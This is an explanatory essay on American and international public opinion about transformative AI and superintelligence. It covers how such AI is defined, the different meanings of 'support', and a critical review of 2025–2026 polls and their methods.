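# Public opinion, democracy and transformative AI

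## What is transformative AI, and what does it mean for the public to support it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. No AI system has had such an effect so far, but leaders of frontier AI companies talk of matching human intelligence within years rather than decades, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in their introduction to the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Public opinion about such systems helps to predict where AI policy will go. It also bears on where policy ought to go, at least if one thinks that people should have a say in what changes their lives. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons for studying opinion. A poll that predicts next year's legislation well may still be a poor guide to which policies would be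 wise.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Many writers start from a definition by Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was helping to decide what Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, should fund, and he wanted a term for AI that mattered because of its consequences, however humanlike or unlike a human it turned out to be. So he compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Since that comparison leaves a lot to judgement, he added three more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough:

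- AI systems can do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems can do, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

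Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two by saying that superintelligence depends on what a system can do, while transformative AI depends on its effect on the world. Surveillance software, for example, could be transformative even if it were useless at writing a letter. Karnofsky expected that any superintelligence would probably be transformative too, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent. AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did and still be worse than people at most other things. A person can therefore want a ban on superintelligence and welcome transformative AI in medicine without contradiction.

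How big is "comparable to the industrial revolution"? Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, went through four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They suggested separating changes of different size. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy and left most of economic life alone. Electricity spread through nearly every industry. The agricultural and industrial revolutions altered the course of civilisation more deeply than either, and the industrial one shows up as a sharp bend in long-run charts of world output. What these changes share, on their account, is that nobody could practically reverse them afterwards. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* stresses that the grantmaker had the very largest kind in mind, far beyond what people usually mean by a "transformative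 technology". (Someone who tells a pollster that AI will transform society may be thinking of self-checkout tills.)

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require transformative AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity, meaning growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for, to at least three to five times its historical average. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a much higher bar: unaided machines must be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. This is close to superintelligence combined with the ability to do physical work.

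AI's capabilities are growing quickly, but as of late 2026 it is not yet transformative by any definition based on its effects. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports that the computing power behind frontier models doubles every six months, and the length of task AI can reliably perform doubles every seven. The seven-month figure is a 2025 estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put that doubling time at only 89 days since 2024. *Redistributive Policies* also finds the economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

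The terminology became more confusing in autumn 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies must now use the new term in their letters, websites and reports, although for now it has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). An agency could therefore describe a routine program that sorts benefit claims as "super intelligence". Companies, private citizens and existing statutes can keep using "artificial intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*). Trump also gave his science adviser until late November to propose a statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. American bills and polls from after September are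 easy to misread as a result, because a politician who wants to ban superintelligence does not want to ban everything that the agencies now call by that name.

### Five things that "support" can mean

Some surveys about AI ask about driverless cars, chatbots or facial recognition, while others ask about AI in general without explaining the term. Transformative AI is even harder to ask about because nobody has lived with it, so people have to imagine it, presumably starting from the chatbots they know.

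"Support" is also ambiguous. It can mean liking AI products, wanting AI development to continue, trusting AI companies, trusting the government to oversee them, or accepting a decision about AI as legitimate even if one would have voted against it.

Ruth is a hypothetical bookkeeper at a building firm in Ohio. She uses a chatbot every working day for letters to suppliers and spreadsheet formulas, and she would be annoyed to lose it. She also wants AI development slowed, because her son is nineteen and she cannot see what work will be left for him. She does not believe that the companies would slow down voluntarily, or that officials in Washington understand the technology well enough to make them.

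| What "support" might mean | A question that would measure it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liking AI products | Do you find chatbots useful? | Yes, every day |
| Wanting development to go on | Should companies keep building more capable AI at the present pace? | No, they should slow down |
| Trusting the companies | Will AI companies act responsibly? | No |
| Trusting the government | Can the government oversee them well? | No |
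| Accepting a decision as legitimate | Would you accept a decision on AI that you had opposed? | It depends who made it, and how |

Ruth's views are consistent, because she likes a product that exists and fears the next one. It is also reasonable to want rules while doubting the people who would write them. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that combination in surveys of Americans and Britons. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on American attitudes, similarly found that people use AI more but have not become more confident in government and industry to govern it. Still, an industry lobbyist could truthfully count Ruth as an enthusiastic daily user, and a campaigner for a pause could truthfully count her as an opponent.

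People's opinions about AI are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that a person who approves of some use of AI may have no intention of using it herself, and that disapproval is a weak sign of whether she will take political action. They distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act. In the 189 public opinion studies they analysed, 88 per cent of the questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, 7 per cent behaviour and 4 per cent emotion. A typical questionnaire would probably record Ruth's judgement of chatbots but miss her dread about her son, which seems more likely to get her to a public meeting.

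Legitimacy needs more care than the other four because the word has two meanings. It can mean that people accept an institution's right to decide, or it can mean the grounds that justify that right. Surveys can measure acceptance, but they can't settle whether the right is justified. Suppose Ruth's county holds a referendum on a new data centre, a warehouse full of computers that run AI. She votes against it, loses, and accepts the result. If the county commissioners had instead approved the same building, on the same terms, in a closed meeting with the developer, she would have joined a lawsuit. Her opinion of data centres is the same in both cases, but she accepts only the first decision. She could still be wrong about whether the commissioners had the right to decide that way, which is a question about grounds. People sometimes reject a fair vote, and they sometimes put up with improper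 decisions because they never hear of them.

Dreksler, Clare and colleagues warn that governance which disregards what people think and feel risks losing legitimacy, by which they seem to mean public acceptance. The title of a RAND survey study of possible systems of AI oversight, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), combines this meaning with another, because consent is a fact about people's attitudes and, in much democratic theory, also what gives a government the right to rule them.

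### Stance, salience, framing and the survey experiment

A person's stance is the side they take on a question. Ruth, for example, wants AI development slowed. Salience is how much an issue matters to her, for instance when she votes. If she chooses her candidate for Congress based only on health insurance, no politician will lose her vote over AI. A large majority with a weak interest in a question can easily lose to a small group that cares intensely about it, so politicians want to know how much people care as well as how many are on each side.

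Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it stands out. A local newspaper can accurately describe the same data centre as a source of construction jobs or as a new load on the county's power lines.

To test whether such a choice of words changes anyone's mind, researchers run a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts. A pollster might send the jobs description to 1,000 people and the power-lines description to another 1,000, then ask everyone whether the county should permit the building. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in age, party and income apart from small chance differences. If, hypothetically, 55 per cent said yes after reading about jobs and 45 per cent after reading about power lines, the text would be the likely cause of the ten-point gap. If the wording had no effect, groups this size would differ by more than about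 four and a half points only one time in twenty.

An ordinary poll cannot do this, since people who have read a lot about power lines may have done so because they already disliked the data centre. But the experiment measures only the effect of one text on an answer given a few minutes later. In real life, Ruth would hear both descriptions several times, as well as her brother-in-law's description.

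### How opinion can reach AI

Public opinion can affect what happens with AI through at least five routes: elections, legislation, local permits, the choices of consumers and workers, and pressure on companies. How well these routes work is an empirical question. They also convey very different parts of what someone like Ruth thinks.

An election conveys a voter's view of AI only if the issue is salient to her, since her single vote also has to cover taxes, abortion and everything else. Its direct effect is to change who holds office. In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These majorities give the party the committee chairs, with the power to summon technology executives and demand documents, but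 they have not yet produced an AI policy. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction.

Voters' wishes have to be more precise to guide legislation than to decide an election. Legislators can respond to letters, polls and the fear of losing their seats at any time, but they have to respond with the text of a bill. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, a cabinet-level department to regulate the industry and a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes rightly insists that these are separate demands. Ruth might well back the pause but have no view on the ban and no faith in the department. The related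 bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict any system whose training takes more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process is running. Both were still in committee when Landes wrote.

Residents can delay the computing power that AI companies depend on by opposing local permits for data centres, which need land, electricity and usually the consent of a town or county. Landes, relying on a count cited by Tom's Hardware, reports roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres during the midterms, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. Voters worried mostly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Local opposition can therefore slow AI down for reasons that have little to do with AI, and someone who likes chatbots and trusts their makers may still vote against a data centre near her home.

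Consumers and workers can act without anyone's permission. Consumers can cancel a subscription or choose a rival product. Employees can refuse to use a tool or bargain through a union for limits on it, and those who work for an AI company can object or resign. But a purchase doesn't reveal why someone made it. Ruth wants AI development slowed, yet she helps fund it every month by paying for her chatbot.

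Finally, journalists, campaigners, investors and customers can press companies to bind themselves beyond what the law requires. Such promises may be weak. On the day Trump renamed AI, executives of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls on them to keep internal controls on their most advanced models, check that the controls work, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee read the findings. The accord is voluntary and specifies no penalties. Arnold & Porter nevertheless expects that such commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. The signatures alone are not evidence that public pressure produced them. The executives signed at the White House at the invitation of Trump, who told reporters that the companies would have to police themselves.

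## What do people think about advanced AI today?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but very few want it to stop. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the order of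 the goals is probably more informative than the eight-in-ten figures.

A week earlier, on 16–18 September, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Someone can consistently want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down and still be ahead. Otherwise, they have to choose, and AP-NORC's ranking suggests that many people would give up staying ahead of China.

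*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls on AI that chose people at random instead of letting them sign up. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew Research Center lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did so in June 2026, while 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, almost everyone chose one or the other: 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. Strong views were nearly all negative, with 17 per cent choosing "extremely bad" and 2 per cent "extremely good".

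These questions are about AI in general, but a few other recent ones come closer to transformative AI or superintelligence. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if a small risk counts, but "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33 per cent saw a *high* risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is still a remarkable number of people, but far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent).

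### Use and worry have grown together

Many people share the position of Ruth, the bookkeeper who relies on a chatbot and wants AI slowed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from half in November 2024 to 72 per cent in July 2026, when 27 per cent used AI every day. Over the same period, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people online and used quotas to make the sample resemble the population, which is weaker than random selection. But Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers in March 2026 and found a similar level of use, with 27 per cent of people volunteering that they had never used AI tools.

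Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows opinion of AI getting worse. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38 to 34 per cent, and the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from undecided people turning against AI rather than from supporters changing their minds.

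Pew's surveys show a different trend. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Use of AI then grew substantially without any increase in this kind of concern. However, more people in Pew's surveys came to expect job losses. In 2026, 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. On a similar Quinnipiac question, the share rose from 56 to 70 per cent in one year. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ran to early October 2026 found that 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, although a threat to workers could also mean lower pay or closer monitoring.

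Comparing individuals gives little reason to think that using AI makes people worry about it. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults, although if worried people avoid chatbots, this comparison would hide some of any worry that use causes. Use hasn't reassured people much either, and it is a poor sign of approval, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21 per cent thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

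People who say they know more about AI are both more concerned and more excited about it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, and 44 per cent were at least somewhat excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31 and 12 per cent. This casts doubt on the hope of some companies that more information will reduce concern.

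Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on the country than about its effects on themselves. Half told ABC News and its partners that AI was good for them personally, eight points more than said it was good for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 per cent of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, while 24 per cent thought it was that risky for themselves. Seventy per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those with a job worried that it would make their own obsolete (up from 21 per cent a year before). Perhaps people know their own jobs better than they know the economy, or they assume that harm is more likely to happen to others.

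The table gives the main American polls of 2026, with the questions shortened.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew, from McClain and Park | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
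| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 | Have you used a major AI tool? Are you worried about AI? | 72% have used one, 50% are worried |
| CBS/YouGov, from CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
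| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

### Democrats and the young have changed their minds

Two of the groups that favoured AI development in 2018 are now among the most worried. GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans that year and published the results in 2019. With other traits held constant, Democrats supported AI development modestly more than Republicans (by a fifth of a standard deviation), and people under 38 supported it more than people aged 38 to 72. Men, graduates, people with high incomes and people with programming experience were also more supportive than others.

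In a 2018 GovAI survey, 82 per cent of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do nearly all economically relevant work better than a typical person, which is much closer to transformative AI than a chatbot is. Support for developing it was about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI. Graduates were more favourable than others to AI in general, but no more favourable to high-level machine intelligence. The survey is too old to describe opinion now, but it shows that people can give a different answer when the question specifies a more powerful system.

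The change since then has been largest among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 56 per cent in June 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 49 per cent. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but has hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Rutgers found that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 per cent in late 2024 to 44 per cent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent.

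President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and opposes slowing AI down, is a likelier cause of the parties' diverging views than the technology itself. Voters of both parties have been watching the same technology, so one would expect it to move them in the same direction. The timing of the change fits Trump's return, though trend surveys like these can't rule out other causes.

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans by over 20 points in two recent polls. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll from the same month, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Yet Eom and colleagues found practically no difference in how risky the two parties thought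 AI was for society, probably because they ran their survey earlier, in October 2025. Pew's 2025 figures for the two parties were also nearly equal, at 51 and 50 per cent, as the parties were changing places.

The CBS/YouGov poll is harder to reconcile with the others because it found in September 2026 that views did not closely follow party. People were divided more by their expectations about jobs, and those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other things. The polls may differ partly because Democrats and Republicans disagree about pace but agree about much else. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans give high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

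Neither party has won much trust on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could do a good job. In October, Ipsos (2026) asked a similar question about thirteen issues, and AI had the highest share answering "neither", at 49 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for corruption in government.

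The age gap in concern has reversed, much as the party gap has. McClain and Park report that 31 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2021, 39 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. Pew's national average has stayed flat since 2023 because some large movements in opposite directions cancelled out.

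Most of the other polls also find young people more worried than older people. ABC News reports that 65 per cent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Jobs are probably part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 per cent of Generation Z (adults born in 1997 or later) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 per cent of people born before 1946. In Pew's survey, however, people aged 65 and over remain the most concerned group, at 59 per cent. Pew's question weighs concern against excitement, and older people may score high because they feel so little excitement. Only 4 per cent of them are more excited than concerned.

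### Where people are more hopeful

People outside North America and Europe are often more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects several cross-country surveys, including an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 59 per cent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and 52 per cent said these products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. Germany, France and Britain have become more positive since 2022 but are still less positive than much of Asia and Latin America.

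More than 80 per cent of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and Stanford HAI also counts this as optimism. I think that is a mistake, or at least a loose use of the word, because a translator who expects to lose her livelihood to AI would give the same answer.

People are hopeful about AI products but also fear what AI will do to work. In 34 of 37 countries, more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). No more than a quarter of people in any of these countries think AI will narrow the gap between rich and poor.

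National wealth may help explain why Indonesians are more hopeful about AI than Canadians. In Pew's survey, worry about jobs and inequality tends to be higher in countries with higher GDP per head. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, around seven in ten adults or more expect job losses. But part of this pattern comes from people who have no view yet. In some middle-income countries, about four in ten or more are unsure what AI will do to jobs. Within many of these countries, richer and better educated people expect losses more often, largely because fewer of them are unsure. Worry in poorer countries may therefore rise as people hear more about AI. Singapore also doesn't fit the pattern, since it is rich and among the most hopeful countries in the Ipsos survey.

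Experience with AI may also help explain why attitudes differ between countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that over 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and that trust in AI was similarly high there. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly, and trust was between 40 and 48 per cent. But the causation could run the other way, since people who trust a tool are more willing to use it. In the United States, use has risen sharply without making people more positive, which also counts against the idea that use creates trust. And in around half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses.

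Some of the difference may come from who answers the surveys. The Melbourne/KPMG survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Its researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, but these controls can't capture the views of people who are not online. Stanford HAI notes that adoption across whole populations is higher in richer countries, the reverse of the workplace pattern, so a skewed sample is a serious possibility. Sampling is a much weaker explanation for Singapore, where nearly everyone is online.

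People in countries that are hopeful about AI also tend to trust their governments. In the Ipsos survey, 81 per cent of Singaporeans and 76 per cent of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans, the lowest share of any country. Trust may help explain the hope, and this explanation at least fits Singapore, but the link is only a correlation, and both answers could reflect general satisfaction with how the country is going. A habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster proposes cannot fully explain the hope either, because it would raise nervousness as well as excitement, which did not happen in China and Indonesia.

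Country rankings deserve some caution. Stanford HAI lists South Korea among the countries where over 60 per cent of people expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but Pew found that around seven in ten or more South Koreans expect it to lead to fewer jobs. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed so completely within about a year, so differences in the questions or samples probably explain much of the gap.

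### Experts expect faster progress and better results

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the American public. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that 73 per cent of the experts and 23 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The shares were 69 and 21 per cent for the economy, and 84 and 44 per cent for medical care. The two groups gave similar answers only on elections, where both were pessimistic, with 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expecting a positive effect.

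The experts' optimism about work had limits. Among them, 39 per cent expected fewer jobs and 19 per cent expected more, compared with 64 and 5 per cent of the public. It is unclear how much weight the experts' view of the economy should carry. People who present papers at AI conferences know how the systems work but may know little about labour markets, and most have chosen careers that depend on AI turning out well. The survey is also two years old, and by autumn 2026 even leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, as the Los Angeles Times notes.

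The public is more frightened of AI than experts are, but expects it to progress more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for forecasts. Where they disagreed about capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent. (The opening summary of Stanford HAI's chapter gives the experts' figure as 80 per cent, which the chapter's own text and chart contradict.) For 2040, experts put the chance of a transformative technological event about 30 percentage points higher than the public did.

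Overestimating how fast AI is improving therefore doesn't explain the public's pessimism well. If the experts are right about speed, most people formed their current views while expecting a slower and smaller change than the one that is coming. Coming to share the experts' forecasts might make them both more worried and more optimistic, since Quinnipiac found that people who feel well informed are both more concerned and more excited.

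## How far can polls about AI be trusted?

Polls about AI mostly agree on which side has the majority, but the percentages depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In June 2026 Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that polls on advanced AI, reports 56 per cent for the same month in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). NBC News got 70 per cent from more than 7,000 adults, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026), published in September. Some people may have changed their minds over the summer, but the answer options probably explain more of the gap. More than a third of people chose the middle answer in Pew's poll, while 19 per cent chose "totally neutral" in AIPI's. In NBC's poll, at most 30 per cent can have chosen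 a middle answer.

### Sampling and weighting

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Suppose it had drawn them at random and all of them had answered. On a question that splits the country evenly, the result would then fall within about 3.1 points of the true figure 95 times out of 100:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. Dividing it by the number of respondents and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the typical gap, due to chance, between a poll's result and the true figure. About 95 per cent of these gaps are smaller than 1.96 standard errors.

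AIPI reports ±4.2 points instead, probably because of weighting. A pollster who reaches too few young men, for example, counts each one she did reach as more than one person. This corrects the sample's balance but gives a few individuals more influence over the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Here it would be (4.2/3.1)², or about 1.8, which would make the poll roughly as precise as a random sample of 550 people. AIPI's report doesn't give a design effect, so this calculation assumes that weighting explains the whole difference.

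A design effect of that size would not be unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one of 1.68 for a poll of 1,330 adults. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry group TechNet, gives a margin of ±2 points for 1,978 registered voters, which matches the simple formula with no adjustment for weighting. A reader who compared only the margins would overestimate the precision of TechNet's poll.

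The formula also assumes random selection, but AIPI's respondents chose to join online panels, and no formula can show how people who join differ from people who don't. Some panel members also click through surveys only to collect a reward. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a comparison of three methods for removing these "bogus respondents", none of which worked reliably.

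This may have distorted the AI Policy Institute's results by age. Concern rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over, while Pew, in the same month, found 55 per cent among adults under 30. The gap with Pew could also come from sampling error, since AIPI's age groups contain only about 200 to 400 people and have margins of error of roughly seven to nine points, or from differences between likely voters and adults in general. Still, careless clicking would spread a group's answers more evenly, and the youngest voters' answers were the most evenly spread: 41 per cent concerned, 33 per cent neutral or unsure and 26 per cent excited. The poll is therefore not good evidence that young people are calm about AI, even though its overall figure is close to Pew's.

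Different pollsters can get different results from nearly the same question. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), but AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. Public concern seems unlikely to have eased over that summer, which ended with leaders of frontier companies calling for a slowdown. An older pair of polls differed even more. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55 per cent in favour and 41 per cent opposed. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question that April and estimated 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent opposed.

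Elections are a rare chance to check pollsters' samples against actual results. Polls before the November 2026 elections got the direction right but understated the Democratic margin by about four points on average across 27 races for governor and US Senate, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). The error was nearly nine points in the Texas and Georgia Senate races. Weighting samples to match how people voted last time may have contributed, since it can make the electorate look too much like the previous one. AIPI also weights its samples this way.

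A four-point error in the margin means an error of only about two points in each side's share, which would barely change a result of 78 to 8. But questions about superintelligence are much harder than those in election polls, which concern a choice that voters will actually make between candidates whose names they know.

### Agreement, invented opinions and question order

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The highest figures from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) all come from questions that asked whether people agreed with a statement. In these, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 per cent that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control, and 82 per cent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When AIPI instead asked people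 to choose between two approaches to federal oversight, or to support or oppose one proposal, 59 to 78 per cent favoured oversight.

This gap doesn't prove that agreement bias caused the difference, because the statements were also easier to accept: they mentioned no drawbacks to an off switch. A pollster could test for agreement bias by reading the opposite statement to a random half of the sample. If 82 per cent of one half agreed that companies must demonstrate control first, and 30 per cent of the other half agreed that companies should be free to go ahead without it, then at least 12 per cent of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

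People also answer questions they have never thought about. Rethink Priorities calls the results "pseudo-opinions", and one of its comparisons suggests they were common in 2023. It estimated that 48 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 per cent expected more harm than good. A few months earlier, Monmouth had found 9 and 41 per cent. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and had offered fewer answer options. Opinions that depend so much on the wording and the choice of answers can't have been very firm.

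Opinions about AI may be firmer now that most Americans have used it, but many people are still undecided. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, asked in January whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, and 29 per cent chose "not sure". When ABC News and its partners asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, almost everyone picked a side, but some of them were probably unsure too.

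Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones by reminding people of a particular side of AI. TechNet asked voters how confident they felt using tools such as ChatGPT before asking what effect AI tools would have on their lives, and 55 per cent were optimistic. Ruth, the bookkeeper, would by then have been thinking of her spreadsheet formulas. If TechNet had first asked about her son's job prospects, she might have answered differently. To find out how many others would have done so, a pollster would have to vary the question order at random.

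### Standards, a ban or no rules

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends mostly on the alternative people are offered. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents first read short descriptions of the key terms, which should have reduced invented opinions, although descriptions can also steer people. Sixty-four per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute asked about nearly the same policy, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, but made people choose between pairs of options.

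| Pollster | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

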